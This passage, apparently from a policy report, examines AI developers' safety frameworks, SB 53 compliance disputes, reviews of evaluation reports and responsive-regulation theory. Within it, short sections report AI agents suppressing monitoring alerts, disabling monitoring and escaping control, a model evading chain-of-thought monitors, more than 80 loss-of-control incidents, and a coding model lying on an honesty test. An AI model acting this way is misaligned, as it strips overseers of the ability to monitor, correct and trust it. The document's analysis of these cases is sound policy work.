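| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High and Critical match Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only for an AI system's ability to speed up AI research |

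Readers can therefore infer from the published Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability that the model is in Tier 3 for cyber offence. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for harmful manipulation. The missing labels in these two categories look more like untidy paperwork than concealment.

The complaint is much stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" before accepting the remaining risk. A model belongs in Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to. It also reported that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was better at respecting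 safety restrictions and drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

These results bear directly on whether Astra had reached Tier 2, but OpenAI did not explain how it had judged them. It could argue that the tiers were still exploratory and that the alignment results already summarised its assessment. A court might accept this, since "where appropriate and practicable" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. But SB 53 exists largely to inform the public, and a reader who compares the framework with the release documents cannot tell what OpenAI concluded about loss of control or whether it used the tiers.

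OpenAI's two frameworks also differ on what happens to the most dangerous models. The legal framework's Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical but omits the promise to halt development. It only prevents OpenAI from deploying a model until OpenAI judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Breaking the promise to halt development would therefore not in itself violate SB 53. But the legal framework is not weaker in every respect, because it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

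### When the tested model may not be the released one

A safety evaluation is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

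The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run further evaluations, which supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card (a report like a system card) for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public had access to a model with no published evaluation for seven days.

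The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. A reasoning mode can improve an old model's score considerably by letting it work on a problem for longer, but that explanation does not help Google much, because its promise covers large performance improvements as well as new models. A better defence is that Google did the evaluation it promised and had not promised to publish within a particular time. If so, it may have kept the promise while giving the public an incomplete or wrong answer.

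SB 53 was already in force, so a legal case would depend on which model Deep Think was using and how Google defined a substantial modification. Google could settle which model it was with its release records. A regulator could ask for those records, but the Midas Project could not.

In April 2025, Meta entered a Llama 4 variant in the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs. The variant had a different name from the public model, "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", and briefly ranked second. Within days, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched what LMArena expected. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules, as Ferrara recounts.

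LMArena is a private ranking, so Meta broke no law, and the word "Experimental" gave attentive readers some warning. Meta wanted a high score, whereas a developer gaming a safety test would want a low one and could give evaluators a weaker or more cautious version than customers receive. The LMArena case suggests that an evaluator can respond quickly if it holds the test data and can change the rules. It also suggests that rules about which version to submit need to be explicit from the start.

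### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which, according to Gallagher, had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

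This is an argument about scope, like those made by the tax lawyers McBarnet studied. It would be persuasive if the limit existed only to protect people who ask a chatbot for information. But a coding model also reports on its own work, for example by telling a programmer that the software passed its tests or that it changed only one file. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own than when it only talks, which seems right if the model is also dishonest in its work. If xAI meant to exclude coding models, it could have said so in the framework it had published the week before.

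The company published the high score, so it did not hide the conflict with its limit. Its conduct was either an openly stated exception or an open breach, depending on how one reads the framework. Either way, it did not violate SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. EU duties for the largest models had begun that month, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a rate of lying.) xAI may have trained the model until it was honest enough to pass, which is what a limit is supposed to make a developer do. It may also have run the test in several ways and reported a favourable result. One score just under a limit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

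The 50 per cent limit also lacks a safety margin. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 50 per cent by three points in either direction, so a model that scores 49 could have a true rate of lying slightly above 50. With a margin, a model would have to score, say, 45 per cent or less to pass. A margin would still not settle whether a model that lies in nearly half of these situations is honest enough to release.

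### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

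The suit does not appear to test SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older and more general. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But a court can decide whether OpenAI deceived or endangered people without deciding what a safety framework required.

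These general laws could therefore apply to conduct that a developer's own framework allows, somewhat as the ban on defeat devices applied to engines that had passed the official test. They are also less predictable. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards.

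Some of the allegations concern the same internal risks as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, having missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. This shows that the danger the disputed requirement was meant to address was real, but not that OpenAI misread its framework in February, when it was dealing with a less capable model.

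The investigation also produced evidence that outside critics could not have obtained. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public, found more incidents later, or chosen a definition to keep the public number low. The dates when OpenAI identified each incident, and any discussion of which ones to disclose, would help a court tell these explanations apart.

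## Systematic reviews of developers' safety frameworks and evaluation reports

Several research groups have assessed many companies' documents against the same criteria, to move beyond disputes over single releases. Most companies score badly, but the scores largely measure what a company has published, so a developer that tests carefully and publishes little may score lower than one that promises a lot and tests poorly.

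### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit, and adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. Scores range from 0 per cent, for a criterion the framework never mentions, to 100 per cent, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four parts of the assessment, another scored the fourth, and two colleagues reviewed everything.

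Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
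| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: thresholds and acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but AI companies have not adopted them. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet the AI companies' median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. In risk analysis, even the companies' best answers are weak, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Companies may have an excuse for vague thresholds, then, but not for lacking internal auditors.

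These percentages are not rates of legal compliance. The criteria are deliberately more demanding than current practice, and the scores reflect whether a process exists, not whether it works. A company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The highest score went to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the researchers scored instead of the company's SB 53 compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

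METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the same twelve companies' policies contain each element. Nine companies had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities. METR quotes the policies without grading them, so a firm promise and a loose one count equally. Stelling and colleagues found that most commitments to pause rely on phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A regulator that checked only whether a framework covered SB 53's ten topics would also miss the difference between firm and loose commitments.

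### How the promises change

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks and compared the changes with what each company said it had changed. xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies described 34 per cent of these only vaguely, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, and did not mention another 30 per cent.

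About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments that companies added also count as changes, the share falls to just under half. Weakenings would have been harder for readers to find, because accounts of the changes failed to identify 70 per cent of them properly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

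The study relies heavily on language models to classify the changes. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded them independently. When two further models classified a sample, their agreement with the final codes on how fully a company had announced a change was about 0.6 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), below the usual minimum of 0.667. They agreed much more closely on whether the account mentioned a change at all, so the 30 per cent figure is more dependable than the total of 64.

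Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions did not improve after SB 53 took effect. The accounts failed to properly identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, and one of the later ones was to Anthropic's voluntary policy. But the law leaves room for incomplete accounts, because it requires a company to justify a material change but not to list every commitment that changed. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its voluntary policy at length but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. It had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions.

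Readers cannot check the list of changes in Anthropic's compliance framework. The list describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. The EU's AI Office could already compare the versions itself, since it receives every update.

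Nobody appears to have published a similar review of the release reports that SB 53 requires. Outsiders could do one in California, but in Europe they would need the full model reports, which developers send only to the AI Office.

### What companies disclose about their conduct

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports its safety evaluations, and counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

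Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The whole team resolved the disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either.

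The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and covers testing in more detail. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while the other four failed. The experts credited the top three companies with testing versions of their models that do not refuse dangerous requests. But no company had tested the flagship model under review in a *human uplift trial*, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

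Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This range suggests that companies have considerable choice over what they disclose, although IBM does not build the most capable models and so has fewer dangerous details to protect. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training computation, which the laws' compute thresholds are based on.

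### Reading an evaluation report

To judge whether a test result shows that a model is safe, readers need to know what result would have concerned the developer. The developer should set that threshold before the test, since otherwise it could draw the line just above whatever score the model gets. Its report should explain why a score below the threshold implies safety, perhaps because human experts score far higher, and describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

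The reader also needs results without safeguards, which show what a thief could do with a stolen model, and results with them, which show what an ordinary customer could do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an early 2025 analysis published by FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions relevant to weapons. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 per cent, but it had answered only 45 per cent of the original questions. A test of refusals alone would have made o1 and Gemini look about equally safe, even though a stolen copy of o1 would have been more useful to an attacker.

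Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped to write. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently, all three settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. Sixteen of the 23 criteria that applied were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation fully and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so others were probably worse, but reporting may have improved since.

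One result in OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 shows how much can depend on these details. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The older o1 had the same score.

| What a reader needs | What a reader could learn about o3 |
|---|---|
| A threshold set beforehand | OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, but the report did not say what results would have changed its conclusion |
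| A reason why the result implies safety | The report gave human experts' scores for comparison, but did not explain why the model's strong biology results left it below the High threshold |
| The elicitation used | The report said that each question had one correct answer to choose, but did not fully describe the elicitation |
| Results with and without safeguards | A score of 59 per cent shows substantial knowledge, but not whether the released model would help someone who openly asked for a weapon |

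SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The identical scores in OpenAI's report were falsely reassuring, because the easier format did not reveal the newer model's improvement.

This was probably not deliberate. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, and the easier format gave o3 a higher score, whereas a developer hiding dangerous knowledge would want a lower one. OpenAI had also made another biology test harder and clearly explained the change.

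OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex was more specific about one part of its elicitation, disclosing that one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81 per cent of the time, so the reported 80 per cent does not mean that the model's attacks were reliable. Reliability may not matter much, though, to an attacker who can keep trying.

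### When developers stopped relying on low scores

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran two websites that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their conclusions. OpenAI, for instance, said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous. One of its systems had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high.

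Stein-Perlman also gave examples of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. On part of another set of research tasks, Anthropic recorded 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had hand-picked his examples. Companies published too little for anyone to estimate how common the problem was.

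Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might be able to help people make biological weapons. They now based their case for safety on filters and on the security of the models' weights. Weak elicitation mattered less for that threshold, because the companies no longer claimed their models fell below it. It still mattered for higher thresholds, such as the ability to help experts create new kinds of weapon.

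The change also gave developers a new way to report selectively. A developer could test its filters against a fixed list of crude requests and accurately report that they blocked 99 per cent, even though a skilled attacker might get past them in an afternoon. To judge the filters, a reader would need to know who attacked them, for how long and with what access, and whether they were running for every customer.

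Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their filters and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were. None of the four companies gave him enough evidence to be confident about security, which is harder to describe publicly without helping thieves.

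### Immature science, secrecy or strategy

A thin report may mean that nobody knows how to write a better one, that the missing details would help attackers or competitors, or that the developer prefers readers not to see them. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Where gaps should appear | How the developer should behave |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | In the hardest questions, at every company and whatever the result | Admit uncertainty and adopt better methods when they become available |
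| Secrecy | In details useful to attackers or competitors | Show the details to a trusted outsider, who can publish a conclusion |
| Strategic choice | Where the missing information would be unfavourable | Loosen thresholds as models approach them, and resist outside checks |

Immature science would explain some of the gaps well. Reed and colleagues studied three reports and found that the developers never stated what evidence would have changed their conclusions. The researchers accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish provisional warning signs in advance, which they could revise later. Readers could then see when a developer had changed its mind, without the developer having to follow a bad threshold.

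A company might plausibly say little about how it protects its model weights for security reasons. Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study scored zero on that subject. But at least one company met each of the three requirements, so Wang and colleagues think others could disclose more without weakening their security. An example question from a biology test might also be sensitive, though OpenAI has previously published such material with the dangerous parts removed.

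Neither explanation works for information that is already public. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind may have left out the comparison because it was unflattering, or its staff may have been in a hurry. Haste would be a much less convincing explanation if the company included experts' scores whenever its models did worse than the experts.

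Changes over time offer some evidence of strategy. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. Stelling and colleagues report that the final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. The timing is suspicious, but a company might also drop a threshold after learning that the test was a poor guide to danger. Zhu likewise does not infer intent from developers' tendency to announce changes less clearly when they weaken a framework, since the people who write the announcements may just be keener to describe new measures.

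The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has offered a broader defence of flexible promises, pointing out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem but warn that if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together. Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results affected companies' decisions much, in which case better reports would not necessarily make anyone safer.

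Outside access would be the best way to tell whether a developer is withholding details to protect sensitive information or for strategic reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent evaluator, who could then state publicly whether the elicitation was good. A developer worried only about leaks should be willing to do this if it trusts the evaluator's security. It would have less reason to control the evaluator's conclusions, yet none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference.

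## Responsive regulation and the studies that tested it

A regulator that receives a thin evaluation report often cannot tell whether the developer was careless, secretive or gaming the rules. Punishing every such developer would antagonise those that had made honest mistakes, but trusting them all would reward the rest. Under *responsive regulation*, an enforcement strategy for this situation, the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to sanctions depending on how the firm behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed the strategy in *Responsive Regulation* to settle a long argument over whether companies obey only threats or respond better to cooperation.

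### From persuasion to loss of licence

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that advocates of punishment and advocates of persuasion were both partly right, because managers have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some managers cared only about money, but others made expensive improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Punishing the second group first insults them and weakens their goodwill. Inspectors who prosecute everything also spend more time in court than in mines. Persuasion alone fails because many firms obey only if evaders face a credible threat of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a wartime American price official, who concluded from experience that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if the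 threat to the evaders was credible.

The strategy recommended in responsive regulation is called *tit for tat*. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it cooperates again. In an invented example, a firm gains 3 points each round if it complies and the regulator is lenient. It gains 5 if it cheats a trusting regulator, but only 1 if it cheats a regulator that is cracking down. Over ten rounds, a firm that always cheats gets 5 once and 1 nine times, a total of 14, while a firm that always complies gets 30. In a single round, cheating earns more, 5 points against 3. Tit for tat therefore works best when the two sides expect to keep meeting, as an AI regulator and a developer with regular releases would.

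The *enforcement pyramid* puts the regulator's responses in order. In Ayres and Braithwaite's main example, they are:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

Most cases should end at the first step, and a firm that puts things right moves back down. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) explains that the order matters because a calculating firm finds it cheaper to comply early, and because people accept a harsh penalty more readily if the regulator has tried gentler methods first.

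The lower steps depend on the top one. If a fine is the worst that can happen, a rich company can treat it as a business cost and ignore the warning letter. A company that could lose its licence has a reason to settle much sooner. No fine would deter some firms, because the offence is so profitable or their managers are irrational, but removing their licence stops them.

But a regulator with only a drastic sanction is weak too. If a broadcasting authority's only power is to take a station off the air, it will almost never do so, and the stations know this. The middle steps give it penalties it can use for ordinary breaches. They also discourage stalling, since a firm can gain from months of negotiation if its refusals go unpunished.

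Braithwaite co-wrote an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found a group of "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as the power to take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. Some may have held back because they were reluctant to confront powerful industries.

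Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for whole industries. A government begins by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can move to *enforced self-regulation*, in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The government can then impose detailed rules of its own and eventually make punishment automatic. SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve a developer's framework.

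### A seat for public interest groups

Conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture or corrupt the regulator. In the study of 96 agencies, regulators were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors repeatedly and recruited from that industry. An AI regulator will oversee few companies and may have to recruit many of its experts from them.

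Rotating inspectors would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also break up useful working relationships. Ayres and Braithwaite's alternative is *tripartism*, which gives a public interest group access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the safety inspector and read the report, and could bring a case if the inspector did not. Firms could capture this group as well, so rival groups must be able to compete for its place. A group without money or expertise would need public funding.

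Under such a system, the Midas Project could have asked for the records showing which model Google's Deep Think was running on. But full access to the records of some AI tests would be dangerous, because they might contain instructions useful for making a weapon. A government could limit access to security-cleared experts, but then fewer groups could compete for the role.

### Nothing to escalate against

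Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to get tough with companies that exploited loopholes, and to gain authority by beating them in court. McBarnet argues that this assumes the regulator will win. A firm that practises creative compliance claims to have obeyed the law, and the regulator cannot sanction the firm until it defeats that claim. The regulator's tone and timing therefore matter much less than whether it has a sound legal case.

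Suppose a developer's framework promises an "appropriate" test of hacking ability, and the developer gives the model only one attempt at each task. The regulator asks for ten attempts, but the developer declines and encloses a legal opinion. If the regulator sends a warning letter, the developer will reply that it has broken no rule. To go further, the regulator must persuade a court that one attempt was not appropriate, and the developer may have replaced the model several times before the court decides.

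Sanctions may then fall mainly on people who cannot afford a legal argument. Burton (2007) notes that in the 1980s the Australian Taxation Office preferred to prosecute small taxpayers for simple breaches rather than large taxpayers with complicated arrangements. Even undisputed tax debts can be hard to collect. McBarnet describes Australian barristers who owed millions of dollars in tax and went bankrupt, amid suspicion that their wealth had stayed in their families.

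The objection is weaker at the bottom of the pyramid, because a regulator can persuade a developer without proving a breach. Some developers would agree to the ten attempts. A government can also move up the industry-wide pyramid without proving that any company broke the existing rules. California's government did something like this in November 2026, when it recommended that the state set baseline standards. But stricter rules also burden the developers that were already testing well, and specific ones give the other developers a new boundary to work around.

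### Powers to look past the wording

McBarnet uses the term "big powers" for laws that let an authority look past literal compliance. She examined how several of them worked in Britain:

| Power | British example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in place of detailed rules | An accounting standard, FRS 5, told companies to report the substance of their transactions | It took nine years and four drafts. Companies demanded guidance, and some treated the resulting examples as new rules |
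| Substance over form | In the *Ramsay* tax case, judges disregarded a circle of transactions that cancelled out, had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch" | Advisers gave later schemes a business purpose, recorded it in the minutes and spread the steps over a longer period |
| Broad definitions | The Companies Act 1989 defined a subsidiary by actual control | Companies formed equal joint ventures that neither partner admitted to controlling |
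| An overriding principle | Accounts had to give a "true and fair view", even if that meant departing from a specific rule | Some argued that companies could put the true picture in the notes and leave the main figures unchanged |

Lenders and analysts calculate a company's debt ratios from the main figures, so a correct note does little to warn them.

The authorities also hesitated to use these powers. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, set up in 1991, could ask a court to make directors pay personally for correcting their accounts. It announced that technical compliance with an accounting standard would not stop it from acting. A decade later, it had never used the true and fair principle against creative accounting. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken nobody to court. Other observers could still point to very aggressive practices, which suggests that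 creative accounting had not died out.

Officials had several reasons for caution. A defeat in court would encourage imitators, and one accounting regulator told McBarnet that "a daft judge can kill a standard". Winning was also risky, because advisers studied the judges' reasons to design the next scheme. After *Ramsay*, the tax authority required its inspectors to get head office's permission before relying on the case. An untested power can frighten companies because nobody knows how far it reaches, but if officials never use it, companies eventually stop worrying and take the inaction as approval.

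McBarnet concludes that changing the law will not be enough unless companies and their advisers also come to see the law as a policy to carry out. The Australian Taxation Office was already appealing to taxpayers as responsible citizens by linking tax to schools, hospitals and roads. She argues that it should ask for compliance with the spirit of the law, and address lawyers and accountants too. Her recommendation follows from her analysis, but she gives no evidence that such appeals work on people who earn fees from designing schemes. Australia later introduced penalties for promoters of tax schemes, which give advisers a reason to be careful whatever they think of the law.

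### Binding principles and non-binding rules

In later work on tax law, Braithwaite proposed making principles binding and treating rules as examples of what the principles normally require. He argued that rules provide more certainty than principles when the conduct is simple, stable and involves little money. When it is complex, changing and lucrative, companies find ways around each rule and legislators add new ones, until the law as a whole is harder to predict than a plain principle would have been.

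An AI law that followed this pattern might require developers to make a serious effort to find out what a model can do, and add that ten attempts per task will normally be enough. A developer that made ten attempts but left out a tool it knew to be decisive would still break the law. This would keep examples from becoming loopholes, as they began to under FRS 5, but only if courts resisted treating the examples as binding.

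Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argues that tax law based on principles can be more certain and less complex than detailed drafting. Braithwaite's research on nursing homes offers some support. Australian inspectors with 31 broad standards reached more consistent ratings than American inspectors with over 500 detailed ones, partly because no inspector could check all 500 and each chose different ones. But the comparison is weak evidence about creative compliance, because the nursing homes were not hiring lawyers to design around the standards.

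Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should consider not only a firm's attitude but also how the firm thinks and works, the institutions around the regulator, how its tools interact, how well the whole system is performing, and changes in any of these. A bigger threat may not help if a company broke a rule because it misunderstood it or because competitors were doing the same. Regulators should also look for harmful conduct that the rules do not cover, since an agency that only counted breaches would record creative compliance as a success. They should change the rules or their methods when these stop working.

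Baldwin and Black also point out that escalating one step at a time can be wrong when the risk is catastrophic. If a regulator learned that a publicly released model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, it should not begin with persuasion. Their approach is more realistic than the pyramid, but it requires more information and staff, and it gives officials less help in deciding what to do next.

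### How responsive regulation performed in Australia

The best-known tests concern the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Under Allan Fels, its chairman from 1995 to 2003, the commission publicised its cases so aggressively that business groups accused it of conducting trials by media. Soon after Fels left, Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, and 999 replied. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 of them by their opinions of the commission:

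| How the business saw the commission | Businesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening: strong, but rather unfair and inflexible | 415 | 46% |
| Unthreatening | 312 | 35% |
| Professional: both strong and fair | 171 | 19% |

Businesses that saw the commission as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that saw it as both strong and fair did better still, and had better attitudes to the law. Ayres and Braithwaite would predict this, although fewer than one business in five saw the commission this way. Parker and Nielsen add that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the commission.

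The survey cannot show that fairness caused the difference, because companies that already took compliance seriously may have had better experiences with the commission. One person answered for each company, and the researchers did not check the answers against what the company did. The survey also measured how businesses managed compliance, not how often they broke the law. Edelman found that judges could mistake compliance procedures for real compliance, and researchers who rely on a survey can make the same mistake.

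Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used the same survey to examine how the commission and businesses reacted to each other during investigations. They tested tit for tat and a "restorative justice" version of the theory, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. Restorative treatment was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

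These results suggest that the pyramid is difficult to put into practice. An official must judge whether a firm is cooperating, and the firm must understand why the official has begun to treat it differently. The results do not refute the pyramid, since the commission seldom used it as the theory prescribes.

The Australian Taxation Office adopted the pyramid as its official compliance model in the late 1990s. Around the same time, it disallowed deductions that tens of thousands of Australians had claimed through mass-marketed investment schemes, and demanded the unpaid tax with interest and penalties. Many refused to pay for years. In 2002, Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 of these investors. Those who thought the office had treated them unfairly trusted it less and resisted it more. People facing a large bill have reason to call it unfair, so the survey does not prove that gentler treatment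 would have collected the money sooner. But the office had in effect started partway up its own pyramid, and it later offered much softer terms.

Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that responsive regulation works, including a review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues of research on corporate crime. It found that combinations of measures, such as inspections together with education and penalties, reduced offending more reliably than single measures. This finding supports giving regulators several tools, but it does not show that they should use them in the pyramid's order.

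None of this research measured creative compliance directly. The closest evidence on that comes from tax.

### Whether anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance

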